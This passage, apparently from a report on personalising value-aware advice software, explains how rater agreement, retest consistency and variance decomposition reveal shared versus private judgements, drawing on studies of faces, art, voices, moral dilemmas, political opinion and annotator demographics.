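r = α / (k − (k − 1) α)

Kramer and colleagues' data provide a check. They asked ten students how much the people in 200 photographs looked like the student's own mother or father. Students with different parents have no reason to agree, and for unfamiliar faces the average correlation between two students was only .08. Cronbach's alpha was .48, but the formula recovers the low correlation from it: r = .48 / (10 − 9 × .48) = .08. If 198 students had agreed just as little, alpha would have been about .95. Hönekopp had earlier found the same mistake in research on attractive faces.

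A high Cronbach's alpha is still useful to anyone who will use only the average rating. Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue this in *k-Rater Reliability*, using a well-known dataset in which 13 people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs. Reliability was .59 for one person's rating and .95 for the 13-person average. Researchers who test language software on this dataset use only the averages, so .95 is the correct figure for them. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures.

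A group of raters can have a lower correlation between single ratings than another group but a more reliable average. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports that single ratings of coherence correlated at .559 among experts and .493 among crowd workers. But the crowd workers' average was more reliable (.829 against .792) because there were five of them and three experts.

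A researcher who trains a model on average answers needs to know whether new raters would produce the same averages, and can check this with Cronbach's alpha or a similar figure. Whether the average suits a particular person, such as Daniel, depends on how closely individuals agree, which r measures.

### The location-sharing study

Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, studied an app that lets parents and children share their locations. They wrote 16 family scenarios, eight with a parent as the main character and eight with a child. The 396 participants, recruited online, each played one of these roles throughout eight scenarios. In one, Paul wants to know when his eight-year-old daughter Mary reaches the park. In the paired scenario, he doesn't want to receive her location while he is in a meeting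 from three to five. Participants wrote a request to solve each problem, then divided a pie chart among friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility to show how far the request supported each value.

Kayal and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha among the participants for each value and role. It ranged from .91 to .99, which they took as a high level of consistency in how people saw the effect on the five values. They suggested that an app might therefore use average profiles and ask each user fewer questions. But alpha rises with the number of people, and each alpha here was calculated from about 198 people if the two roles were about equally common. With that many people, alpha can be this high even when any two of them agree only weakly on average.

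| Reported alpha | Value and role | r with 198 raters | r with 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| .99 | Privacy (both roles), safety (parent) | .33 | .50 |
| .98 | Safety and independence (child) | .20 | .33 |
| .97 | Friendship (both roles), responsibility (parent) | .14 | .24 |
| .94 | Independence (parent) | .07 | .14 |
| .91 | Responsibility (child) | .05 | .09 |

At a correlation of .14, one person's answers account for about 2 per cent of the variation in another's (.14 squared). At .33, they still account for only 11 per cent.

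The calculation assumes that the analysis treated participants as the test questions, which is the natural reading of Kayal and colleagues' description. They don't report the exact number of people each alpha is based on. With only 100 people, the correlations would be higher but still modest for most values, as the last column shows. Rounding also matters when alpha is this close to 1. A reported .99 could be anything from .985 to .995, which with 198 raters puts r between .25 and .50. Each role had only eight scenarios, so a different eight might have produced noticeably different figures.

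The pie chart also limits what the participants could agree about. The slices had to add up to the whole, so anyone who gave more to safety had to give less to something else. Participants also couldn't show that a request harmed a value. Someone who thought that tracking Mary was bad for her independence could only make that slice very small, and someone who thought it made no difference could give the same answer.

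### Why average answers can predict well

Kayal and colleagues also tested whether the profiles could predict people's choices. When a participant's two requests conflicted, for example because Mary might reach the park at four o'clock, the participant said which one they preferred. The researchers compared each request's profile with the participant's general priorities among the five values, expecting the participant to prefer the request that matched more closely. They did this once with the participant's own impact profiles and once with profiles averaged over all participants, using the participant's own priorities both times. They dropped 517 cases in which the requests didn't conflict, leaving 1,067.

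All the models accounted for which request came first, because participants preferred the later one 65.5 per cent of the time. They also allowed for differences between participants. "Norm type" in the table means whether a request was to share a location or not to share it.

| Information added | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 68.4% |
| Own impact profiles | 72.3% |
| Average impact profiles | 74.4% |
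| Own and average profiles | 75.1% |
| Norm type | 77.6% |
| Norm type, own and average profiles | 77.9% |

Values therefore helped, but norm type helped more. Adding the profiles to norm type gained only 0.3 percentage points, although statistical tests showed a slight improvement in the model's fit. Kayal and colleagues mention no separate test data, so all these percentages may be somewhat higher than the models would achieve with new people.

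The average profiles did at least as well as people's own. Adding average profiles to people's own brought a significant improvement, but adding people's own profiles to the average ones did not. People may see the effects of a request in much the same way, but noise reduction could also explain the result. Participants make different errors with the pie chart, so averaging over 198 people mostly cancels these errors out, while each person's own profile retains them.

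An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 14% of the variation in Ruth's answers comes from views everyone shares, 14% from her lasting personal outlook, and 72% from slips and passing moods. If the same split holds for everyone, two people's answers correlate at .14, as in the table above. Ruth's real view is the shared and personal portions together, or 28% of the variation. Her single answer correlates with that view at .53 (the square root of .28), while the average of 198 people's answers correlates with it at about .70. The average therefore predicts Ruth's real view better than her own answer does, even though half of that view is hers alone.

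The average would also predict best if people had no lasting differences and the other 86 parts were random error, so the prediction test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Doing so would require participants to divide the pie charts for the same requests twice. They repeated the task only for their general priorities, before the first scenario and after the last. Cronbach's alpha for the two answers was .52 for privacy and .75 for friendship, which corresponds to correlations of only .35 and .60 between the first and second answers, even within a single session.

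## Separating lasting differences from inconsistency

People are inconsistent in their own judgments, so low agreement between them doesn't show that their tastes differ. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006), a study of how people judge the attractiveness of faces, illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which two judges' ratings typically correlate at .40. If the judges rate the same faces again and each judge's new ratings also correlate at .40 with their own old ones, they agree with each other as closely as they agree with themselves. Whatever is stable in their ratings is then shared, and the rest is inconsistency. But if each judge's new ratings matched their old ones exactly, the same .40 between judges would mean that their tastes were stable and rather different.

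A model can learn that Daniel hates losing at cards, because that will still be true next month, but it can't learn to predict when he will misread a question. Anyone building a personal model first needs to know how much of the disagreement between people comes from lasting differences.

### The parts of a rating

Statisticians treat each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + person + situation + person-by-situation + occasion

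The overall mean is the average of everyone's ratings of every situation, and each of the other terms moves a rating above or below it. "Person" is someone's general tendency to rate high or low. "Situation" is how far people in general rate one evening above or below the others. "Person-by-situation" is a lasting difference in how one person rates one evening, beyond what the person's general tendency and the evening's general appeal predict. "Occasion" covers whatever would change if the same person rated the same evening at another time, such as a passing mood, a misreading or a careless click.

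Suppose the overall mean rating on the slider from −10 to 10 is 1. Ruth usually rates evenings one point higher than other people do, and people usually rate card evenings two points higher than other evenings. We would expect her to give the card evening a 4, but she gives it a 7. The extra three points may come from a love of cards, from good news she had just before she answered, or from both. We can't tell which from a single rating. If she rates the evening again a month later, another 7 would make a love of cards more likely, while a 4 would make the good news more likely.

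One repeated rating is weak evidence about one evening, but researchers can use many repeated ratings to estimate how large each kind of departure usually is. When Ruth rates an evening twice, only the occasion changes, so the gap between her two ratings comes from occasion alone. Both ratings contribute to the gap, so the occasion variance is half the average squared gap across many people and evenings. Researchers then calculate the variance left in single ratings after accounting for each person's average and each situation's average. This remainder contains both person-by-situation and occasion variance, so subtracting the occasion variance leaves the person-by-situation variance. Without a second round of ratings, researchers can't separate the two.

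A full analysis has a few more terms, such as one for a judge who is more generous in the second session than in the first. In Hönekopp's three experiments, none of these extra terms made up more than 3.3 per cent of the variation.

### What a second rating can reveal

Suppose the variances are 1.0 for situation, 0.3 for person, 0.9 for person-by-situation and 0.8 for occasion. To find how closely two people's ratings correlate across situations, we can ignore the person variance, because a correlation takes no account of a constant gap between two people. One person's ratings therefore vary from situation to situation by 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7. Two people have only the situation part in common, while one person who rates everything twice also keeps her person-by-situation part:

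two people: 1.0 / 2.7 = .37

one person with herself: (1.0 + 0.9) / 2.7 = .70

Dividing .37 by .70 gives .53, the same as 1.0 / 1.9. So 53 per cent of the lasting variation in a person's judgements across situations is shared with everyone else, and the other 47 per cent is particular to that person.

The correlation of .37 between people could have come from very different groups. In each row of this table, the situation variance is 1.0, and the person-by-situation and occasion variances add up to 1.7.

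| Person-by-situation | Occasion | Two people | One person with herself | Shared part of lasting judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | .37 | .37 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | .37 | .70 | .53 |
| 1.7 | 0 | .37 | 1.00 | .37 |

Researchers who asked each person only once could not tell these groups apart. Yet in the top row, a shared model could predict every person's judgments as well as any other model, and personal models would only fit noise. In the bottom row, a shared model would miss most of what each person thinks, and a personal model could learn all of what it missed.

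### The beholder indices

Hönekopp calls the part of lasting judgement that belongs to the individual "private taste", and measures it with a beholder index, named after the proverb about beauty. There are two versions:

bi₁ = person-by-situation / (person-by-situation + situation)

bi₂ = (person-by-situation + person) / (person-by-situation + person + situation)

With the variances above, bi₁ is 0.9 / 1.9 = .47 and bi₂ is 1.2 / 2.2 = .55.

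The versions differ in how they treat someone who rates everything low. Daniel may enjoy evenings out less than Ruth, or he may enjoy them just as much but save the top of the scale for weddings. bi₁ treats his low average as a habit of using the scale, and bi₂ treats it as part of his taste. Hönekopp timed how long 100 students looked at each photograph before rating it. Students looked longer at attractive faces, and those who gave higher ratings on average also tended to look longer (correlations of .23 to .31). So a low average seems to reflect some real lack of enthusiasm, and bi₁ probably understates private taste somewhat.

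As with measures of agreement, the choice depends on whether the software only ranks evenings, which suits bi₁, or suggests only evenings above a fixed score, which suits bi₂.

### Faces, paintings and voices

The best measurements come from research on taste. Hönekopp ran three experiments in Germany, in which groups of 31, 31 and 100 people rated 54 to 77 photographs of faces twice, a week apart. The faces and raters in the second experiment were Asian, Black and White. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) used the same method with 95 women, who rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces. They told half the women to go by their own taste and the other half to judge how much other people would like each picture. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024)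 played 62 listeners 330 short recordings of 22 trained singers, who sang in three styles and spoke in two. The listeners attended two sessions, no more than two weeks apart.

| What people rated | bi₁ | bi₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, Hönekopp's first experiment | .49 | .57 |
| Faces, second experiment | .56 | .65 |
| Faces, third experiment | .44 | .57 |
| Faces, own taste (Leder and colleagues) | .36 | .44 |
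| Faces, others' taste (Leder and colleagues) | .27 | .33 |
| Paintings, own taste (Leder and colleagues) | .74 | .79 |
| Paintings, others' taste (Leder and colleagues) | .68 | .73 |
| Voices, range over five styles (Bruder and colleagues) | .59–.75 | .80–.90 |

Private taste, as measured by bi₁, accounts for between a third and just over half of lasting judgement about faces, and for well over half with paintings and voices. Even the lower figures allow large disagreements. In Hönekopp's second experiment, one judge ranked the face with the highest average rating first, while another ranked it 30th out of 60.

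These percentages exclude inconsistency, so they don't measure how predictable anyone is. The listeners' two sets of ratings correlated at only .49 on average, and individual correlations ranged from −.13 to .78. A listener near the bottom of that range has hardly any stable preferences, private or shared, for a model to learn.

The index also depends heavily on which items people rate. When Hönekopp reanalysed his data using only the faces of medium attractiveness, bi₁ averaged .84 across the three experiments. With only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to .35. The private variance was almost the same in both sets (0.64 and 0.68), but the shared variance rose from 0.13 to 1.26, because nearly everyone can tell a very attractive face from a very unattractive one. Similarly, a set of situations that includes both weddings and burglaries would make people's values look alike. Advice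 software mostly chooses among ordinary ways to spend an evening, so researchers should test it on those, where private differences will probably make up a larger share of the variance.

*Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023) confirms that more varied faces make judgements look more shared. It also found that judgements of directly visible traits, such as masculinity, were mostly shared, while judgements of less visible ones, such as trustworthiness, were mostly private. Yes-or-no answers produced more shared variance than a scale with several points. A study that records only whether an evening promotes enjoyment may therefore make judgements look more shared than one that uses a slider, even with the same people and evenings.

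A large person-by-situation variance can reflect lasting differences in belief rather than taste. The women who judged by other people's taste were all estimating how much people in general like each picture, which has one correct answer. Yet for paintings bi₁ fell only from .74 to .68. These women had lasting, conflicting beliefs about what other people like, so many of those beliefs must have been wrong. Their average ratings of the paintings correlated at only .64 with those of the women who went by their own taste, compared with .98 for faces. If Daniel always used "enjoyment" in his own sense, or always imagined that the players were gambling, that would also show up as a lasting difference in a retest.

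### A shortcut from two correlations

Many studies report how closely people agree with each other and with themselves, but not the variances. Dividing the first correlation by the second, as in the worked example, then gives a rough estimate of the shared part. For the paintings, two women's ratings correlated at about .20 and one woman's two sets at .71, so the estimated shared part is .28 and the private part is .72, close to the values of bi₁ in the table.

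The shortcut works less well for the face ratings that Kramer and colleagues collected. When ten students judged how dominant unfamiliar people looked, the correlation was .37 between different students and .62 between the same student's first and second ratings. The shortcut puts the shared part at 60 per cent, but the researchers' variance analysis puts it at 45 per cent. Differences in how widely the students spread their ratings may explain part of the gap. If Ruth's ratings run from −8 to 8 and Daniel's from −2 to 2 in the same order and proportion, they correlate perfectly, but a variance analysis finds a lasting difference between them. Both estimates are also imprecise because there were only ten raters. The students gave both sets of ratings in one session, so they may have remembered some of their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

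### The ceiling set by a person's own consistency

Even a perfect model of Ruth would get some of her answers wrong, because nobody can predict her slips and passing moods from a description of the evening. In the worked example, a model based on her lasting view of every situation would explain 70 per cent of the variation in her ratings across situations. The best possible shared model, based only on how people in general rate each situation, would explain 37 per cent.

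These percentages equal the two correlations found earlier, but a model's predictions can correlate more highly with Ruth's ratings. The limit is the square root of each correlation, which is .84 for the perfect personal model and .61 for the best shared one. Kramer and colleagues describe retest reliability as an upper bound on how closely raters can agree with each other, which is reasonable for two people because both make slips. A model's predictions needn't contain any slips, so they could correlate at .75 with Ruth's ratings even though her own two sets of ratings correlate at only .70. Anyone who took .70 as the ceiling would wrongly conclude that such a model could not be improved.

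The ceiling also depends on what the model has to predict. If Ruth rates every situation twice and researchers use the average, the occasion variance falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The perfect personal model would then explain 1.9 / 2.3, or 83 per cent, of the variation. Asking people twice therefore makes the test fairer and gives the model better data to learn from.

When a model predicts labels or choices, its accuracy is limited by how often people give their own usual answer. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Their larger study had 82 participants, who saw certain pairs twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life and patient B would gain 20, but A had waited longer and had an elderly dependant. Participants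 chose A 52.9 per cent of the time, so a shared model that always predicted A would do little better than chance. But on average each participant gave their own more frequent answer 86.4 per cent of the time. A model that predicted each person's usual answer would therefore be right about 86 per cent of the time, and no model could do much better without information about the occasion.

The 86.4 per cent figure slightly overstates how consistent people were. Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 answers would give their more frequent answer about 59 per cent of the time on average, because chance rarely produces an even split. The gap between 59 and 86 per cent is still far too big for coin-tossing to explain, so most of the disagreement about this pair was lasting. For three easier pairs, at least 99 per cent of all choices went to the same patient, and individuals were just as consistent.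 A shared model would predict those choices almost perfectly, so personal models could add almost nothing.

The ceiling is lower for some people than for others. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, put similar choices to 404 people who completed between three and five sessions. People departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour. The simple models that the researchers trained to predict these choices had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher for the least stable people than for the stable ones. If a model does badly for Daniel, one should therefore check how consistent he is before concluding that he has unusual values.

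### Retests that compare people on one question

Psychologists often calculate a retest correlation another way, by correlating everybody's first answers to one question with their second answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, did this with 288 people and six moral dilemmas. In each dilemma, a character could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make the repetition less noticeable.

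The correlation ranged from .55 to .74 across the dilemmas, with an average of .66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. These reversals averaged 3.56 points, so they weren't just small shifts around the midpoint. They were also widespread, with 54 per cent of participants reversing at least one judgement.

A 14 per cent reversal rate can arise when only about 8 per cent of answers go against people's usual views, because either of the two answers could be the odd one out. This estimate assumes that every answer has the same independent chance of going against the person's usual view. It is only rough, because some people must be less settled than others.

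The .66 estimates how much of the spread between people on a single dilemma is lasting, which is a different quantity from the .70 in the worked example. The situation variance is not included, because everyone is rating the same situation. The person variance now counts, because it helps explain why Ruth's rating is higher than Daniel's. With the variances used earlier, the correlation across people would be (0.3 + 0.9) / (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.8) = .60.

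Putting this .60 into the shortcut would give .37 / .60 = .62 for the shared part, when the right answer is .53. The error would be much larger if the situations differed more widely. With a situation variance of 3.0, two people would correlate at .64 across situations, but the correlation across people would still be .60, so the shortcut would put the shared part above 100 per cent. The shortcut requires each person's consistency across situations, which the dilemma study doesn't report.

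### How political opinions divide up

*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, by Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), also looks at the spread between people on one question at a time, but splits the lasting part of that spread in two. It uses a survey that asked Americans about 13 policies, including taxes, abortion and gun control, in January 2014 and again in late February. The first round had 1,137 respondents, 513 of whom also answered the second.

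The model assumes that each answer reflects an underlying position on a continuous scale:

position = (ideology × weight of the issue) + idiosyncrasy + instability

Ideology is a single number for each person, and each issue has a weight that measures how strongly ideology affects opinions on it. Idiosyncrasy is a lasting opinion on one issue that the person's ideology doesn't predict. Instability is whatever differs between the two rounds. Averaged over the issues, ideology accounted for 14 per cent of the variation, idiosyncrasy for 42 per cent and instability for 45 per cent.

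More than half of the variation was therefore lasting. That is slightly less than in the moral dilemmas, but the questions and statistical methods differ too much for a close comparison. Using only the first round, Lauderdale and colleagues got almost the same figure for ideology but could not separate idiosyncrasy from instability.

Ideology, the best single setting for these 13 issues, captured only about a quarter of the lasting differences, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to describe each person with one setting. Adding a second setting raised the share of all variation explained from 14 to 24 per cent, still less than half of the lasting variation. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026) also finds widespread idiosyncratic opinion in British surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly. But the figures depend on who is answering. On the policies put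 to both groups, ideology explained 55 per cent of the variation among American state legislators and 15 per cent among ordinary citizens.

Instability also made up less of the variation among people who knew a lot about politics (38 per cent) than among those who knew less (51 per cent). When the researchers grouped answers only by whether people wanted policy to move left, move right or stay the same, ideology's share rose to 20 per cent, and the whole increase came from a fall in instability. People seem surer of which direction they want policy to move than of how far. If value impact is similar, Ruth may be fairly consistent about whether an evening helped or harmed her enjoyment but much less consistent about whether to rate the effect 5 or 8.

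### Telling inconsistency from a change of mind

Two rounds of answers can't show whether a person made a mistake or changed their mind, and a model should use the answers differently in each case. If Daniel's ratings vary at random, the average of all of them is the best estimate of his view. If he has come to like cards, the model should rely only on his latest answers.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third round, which 241 completed properly. They reasoned that someone who changes a judgement for a good reason will usually stick to the new one. But the odds of a change between the second and third rounds were about three times as high for judgements that had already changed between the first and second. Inconsistency would produce this pattern, because one odd answer in the second round differs from both the first answer and the third.

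They also found that people who scored higher on tests of open-mindedness and reflection were no more likely to shift their ratings. Finally, they asked participants whether they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. About 16 per cent said yes, and these people accounted for about 17 per cent of the shifts between the first two rounds, hardly more than their proportional share. People may not always notice or remember why their view shifted, and none of the three tests rules out a few well-reasoned changes. But all three suggest that such changes were probably a small part of the total.

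Three or more rounds allow another test, which Lauderdale and colleagues take from the political scientist Philip Converse. If opinions really change, answers from neighbouring rounds should be more alike than answers from distant ones, but if people are only inconsistent, the length of the gap shouldn't matter. The kidney choices show some change of this kind. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session, and two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart.

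This doesn't contradict the results for the moral dilemmas, because a person's answers can gradually change without any new reasons. Some participants in the kidney study appeared to consider fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of comparing eight characteristics at a time. It's impossible to tell which from their choices alone, so it helps to ask people to explain a few of their changed answers.

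### What a study of value impact would need

Nobody appears to have published a decomposition of this kind for value impact. Research on faces, art, voices, moral dilemmas and politics makes it likely that lasting differences and inconsistency are both substantial, but we can't tell from it how large either would be for a question such as whether a card evening promotes enjoyment of life. The private share ranged from about a quarter to three-quarters even within the one experiment on faces and paintings.

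The missing study would not be hard to run. The same people would read descriptions of ordinary situations and say how each would affect their own enjoyment, then answer again at least a week later with the situations in a new order. About 60 raters and 30 situations is a sensible minimum. Each person should rate every situation more than twice, because an estimate from two ratings can shift noticeably depending on which two the researchers collect. Three rounds would produce 60 × 30 × 3 = 5,400 ratings for each value and allow a first check for changes of mind. Among the taste experiments, only Bruder and colleagues and Hönekopp's third experiment had 60 raters judging the same items, and all of the experiments stopped at two ratings.

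If people rate only their own evenings, their ratings can't provide the full decomposition, however many times they repeat them. But if Ruth rates 20 of her own evenings and rates them again a week later, the two sets of ratings show how consistent she is, and therefore how accurately any model could predict her ratings.

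## Finding out who differs from whom

Lasting differences between people are more useful for prediction if they follow a pattern. If card games please people in one country and bore people in another, or appeal to anyone who prizes excitement, a model could make a reasonable guess about Daniel's ratings before he had rated any evenings. Without such a pattern, the model would have to rely on his own answers.

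Researchers can compare groups, relate people's judgements to their traits and values, or search the ratings for hidden dimensions. Each method can produce a pattern that looks convincing but barely helps predict what one person will say.

### Comparing groups

The simplest test is to average each group's ratings of each situation and compare the averages. If women rate every evening a point higher than men do, a model should put the evenings in the same order for everyone. But if women rate card evenings higher than men do and parties lower, the model may need a person's sex as an input to rank the two.

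Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men rate the card evening on the slider from −10 to 10. The women average 2.8 and the men 2.0, with a standard deviation of 4 within each sex. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times, so it is almost certainly real. Yet sex accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance in ratings. Someone who guessed the overall average for everybody would typically miss by 4.02 points, and guessing the average for each person's sex instead would reduce that to 4.00.

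With enough people, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. A difference is useful to a model only if accounting for it noticeably reduces the model's errors for people whose answers the researchers didn't use to find it.

### Differences between and within countries

Most of the research on countries concerns how important people consider different values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Conformity was the only value that looked like a good measure of a country's shared culture.

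*Sharing the Same Political Ideology Yet Endorsing Different Values* (Hanel, Zarzeczna and Haddock, 2019) reports figures for each value from a survey of 40,185 people in 20 European countries and Israel. Among people who placed themselves in the political centre, country accounted for an average of 8 per cent of the variation in each value, least for stimulation and most for benevolence. At 8 per cent, two people from the same country differ on average only about 4 per cent less than two people from different countries.

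Some of the variation within countries is noise, because the questionnaire had only two questions for most values. Its median Cronbach's alpha was .59, which suggests that about 41 per cent of the variation in a typical score was error. Country would then account for closer to 14 per cent of the remaining variation, which is still a small share. Political labels can't replace asking people about their values either. People on the far left differed from one another more than centrists did on all ten values, and people on the far right did on nine.

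Economic preferences also vary substantially between countries, and even more between people within a country. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about patience, risk taking, altruism, trust and the willingness to return favours or take revenge. To measure patience, for instance, they asked people to choose five times between money today and a larger sum in a year, adjusting the later sum after each answer to find the amount at which the person valued both options equally.

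These surveys measure what people care about or prefer in general, so they are only indirect evidence about value impact. Nationality may still matter for particular situations, as it did when Brazilian and British students matched travelling to different values.

### Predicting one rater from demographics

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a person will behave like the average member of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps predict which online comments a particular rater will call toxic. They had 111,780 labels from 5,002 people, about 22 each. Their basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each rater that learned that person's habits. Another version added a layer for each group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34.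 As a control, they also shuffled people among the groups at random.

The researchers scored the models with F1, which balances the share of a model's "toxic" labels that are right against the share of toxic comments it finds. They averaged this with the same score for "non-toxic"; a perfect result is 100. For women, the basic model scored 62.23, the version with real gender groups 62.25 and the version with random groups 62.41. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. Real groups did not significantly improve on either alternative, whether based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

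The random groups are a valuable control because extra layers can improve a model even when the groups mean nothing. But demographics had little room to improve predictions in this experiment, because the basic model had already learned from each rater's own labels. A group could add only information missing from those labels. The researchers also used one attribute at a time, although being a man may predict different judgments at different levels of education.

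Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, removed both limitations. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans, who judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of texts. The model received either the text alone or the text with a description of the rater's race, age, gender and education, a number identifying the rater, or both.

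The description improved the model's predictions for new texts judged by familiar raters, but the identifying number helped much more, and adding the description to the number made little difference. With raters the model had never encountered, the description was almost no better than the text alone, so the improvement with familiar raters does not show that combining attributes solved the problem.

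This is because some raters had a combination of attributes that nobody else shared, so the description identified them individually. Predictions improved most for these raters, and did not improve consistently for raters with common combinations. If Daniel is the only white man aged 40 to 44 with a college degree in the data, a model can learn to link that description to his personal habits, and it will look as though it has learned something about white male graduates in their forties.

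In 2023, adding a single demographic attribute did not detectably improve a model that already had a person's own labels for one task. The 2025 experiments extended this result to combinations of four attributes, five tasks and, most importantly for advice software, new people. They also showed that researchers should keep some people out of the training data entirely, because testing only on new texts would have made demographics look useful.

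Orlikowski and colleagues mention a conflicting result from *When the Majority Is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023), which found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings while raters' ID numbers made them worse. Differences in the data or the models may explain the conflict. Demographics are more likely to help when a text concerns the rater's own group, since people from some groups, including LGBTQ people, tend to find attacks on their own group more toxic. An ordinary card evening has no such connection to anyone's identity, though one held on a holy day might.

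### Relating judgements to traits and values

Values and personality are probably closer than age or sex to whatever makes people judge differently. The usual test is a regression, which estimates how ratings change with each trait. A simple version is

rating = a + b × trait + c × feature + d × (trait × feature)

Suppose the trait is how much someone hates losing, the feature is how competitive an evening was, and we measure each relative to its average. Then b is how much higher or lower bad losers rate evenings in general, c is the effect of competition on an average person, and d is how much that effect changes for bad losers. Only d can make the model rank the evenings differently for Ruth and Daniel. So a useful result is a d large enough to improve predictions for new people.

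*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used regressions of this kind to study judgements of harm. A hundred Americans each rated 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The researchers chose many borderline requests, including one about the objects that academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. They also recorded ten demographic facts and 21 psychological scores for each rater, including how important each of Schwartz's ten values was to that person.

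| Information in the regression | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the request | 27.3% |
| Traits of the rater | 2.3% |
| Traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |
| Features, traits, and combinations of the two | about 30% |

Li and colleagues reduced the psychological scores to three summary scores, which left 13 traits. Ten were significantly related to the ratings. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But together, the traits explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation. The analysis didn't include combinations of traits and features, so the traits could account only for how high or low each person rated overall.

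The combinations (d in the formula) were also weak. In the largest, raters who leaned towards power and authority reacted more strongly to sexual content, with a coefficient of .036 in standard deviations. If this effect didn't overlap with others, it would account for only about 0.1 per cent of the variation (.036 squared).

Even the 2.3 per cent may be too high. The regression accounted for many people rating the same request, but not for the same person giving 150 ratings, so it probably overstated how certain the effects of the traits are. With only 100 people, 13 random numbers attached to each person would explain about 13 per cent of the differences between their average ratings. If those differences made up a fifth of all the variation, the random numbers would explain 2.6 per cent of it. The regression also used 42 features to describe only 150 requests, so the figure for the requests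 is probably too high for the same reason.

Another part of the study suggests that the raters' own answers contained more useful information than these traits. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 ratings of 100 requests as examples and had it predict a person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average when the examples were the person's own ratings, and by 25.4 when they were everyone's average ratings. When the model first turned the person's ratings into a written list of values and then predicted from the list, the error was 23.3 points, so the list evidently lost some of the information in the ratings. Part of the gain from personal ratings may come from learning whether someone rates high or low in general. Since everyone rated each request only once, we can't tell how much of the remaining error is inconsistency that no model could predict.

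Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, compared people's whole sets of value priorities. They trained a model to recognise which of Schwartz's ten values a comment touched on and applied it to 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 Reddit users. They assumed that people care most about the values they mention most, then checked whether pairs of users who disagreed in a discussion had less similar priorities than pairs who agreed.

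They ran 100 tests, using five forums, four measures of similarity and five minimums for how often a user had to mention values. Only six tests supported a link between different values and disagreement, and most gave evidence against one. Five of the six came from the forum about Black Lives Matter, where users' priorities varied most. The other came from the Brexit forum, where a high minimum had left few users to compare.

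The five results come from overlapping sets of users in one forum, so they are much weaker evidence than five separate findings would be. They may reflect a real effect that appears when priorities are varied and relevant to the topic, or something peculiar to that forum. In a smaller study, 26 people filled in a values questionnaire and judged whether they agreed with 22 posts. Most of the tests were inconclusive, and 26 people are too few to settle whether errors in the estimated priorities hid a link in the larger study.

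People with the same priorities can reach opposite judgements, as in Ponizovskiy and colleagues' hiring story, so there is also good reason to expect only a weak link between priorities and judgements. Two Reddit users who both value security may disagree about Brexit because one thinks it makes Britain safer and the other doesn't.

### Looking for hidden dimensions

The traits that researchers think to measure may not be the ones that matter. A search for hidden dimensions avoids this problem because it uses only the ratings. Researchers make a table with a row for each person and a column for each situation, and remove each person's general tendency and each situation's general appeal. They then find a setting for each person and a weight for each situation that come as close as possible to reproducing what is left:

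departure ≈ person's setting × situation's weight

If Daniel's setting is −2 and the card evening's weight is 1.5, the model lowers his predicted rating by 3 points. Researchers can fit a second dimension to whatever the first leaves unexplained. They guess what a dimension means by looking at the situations with the largest weights, which might be competitive evenings at one end and quiet ones at the other. The ideology score for American opinions works much the same way, and a 25-question calibration test for new users, described later, also uses hidden dimensions.

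This procedure can mislead because it finds dimensions even in noise. Suppose 60 people rate 30 situations completely at random. The procedure selects the best-fitting dimension first, and by luck alone that dimension would explain about 9 per cent of the variation, which a researcher could probably still interpret as meaningful. If the variation were spread evenly over 30 dimensions, each would explain about 3 per cent.

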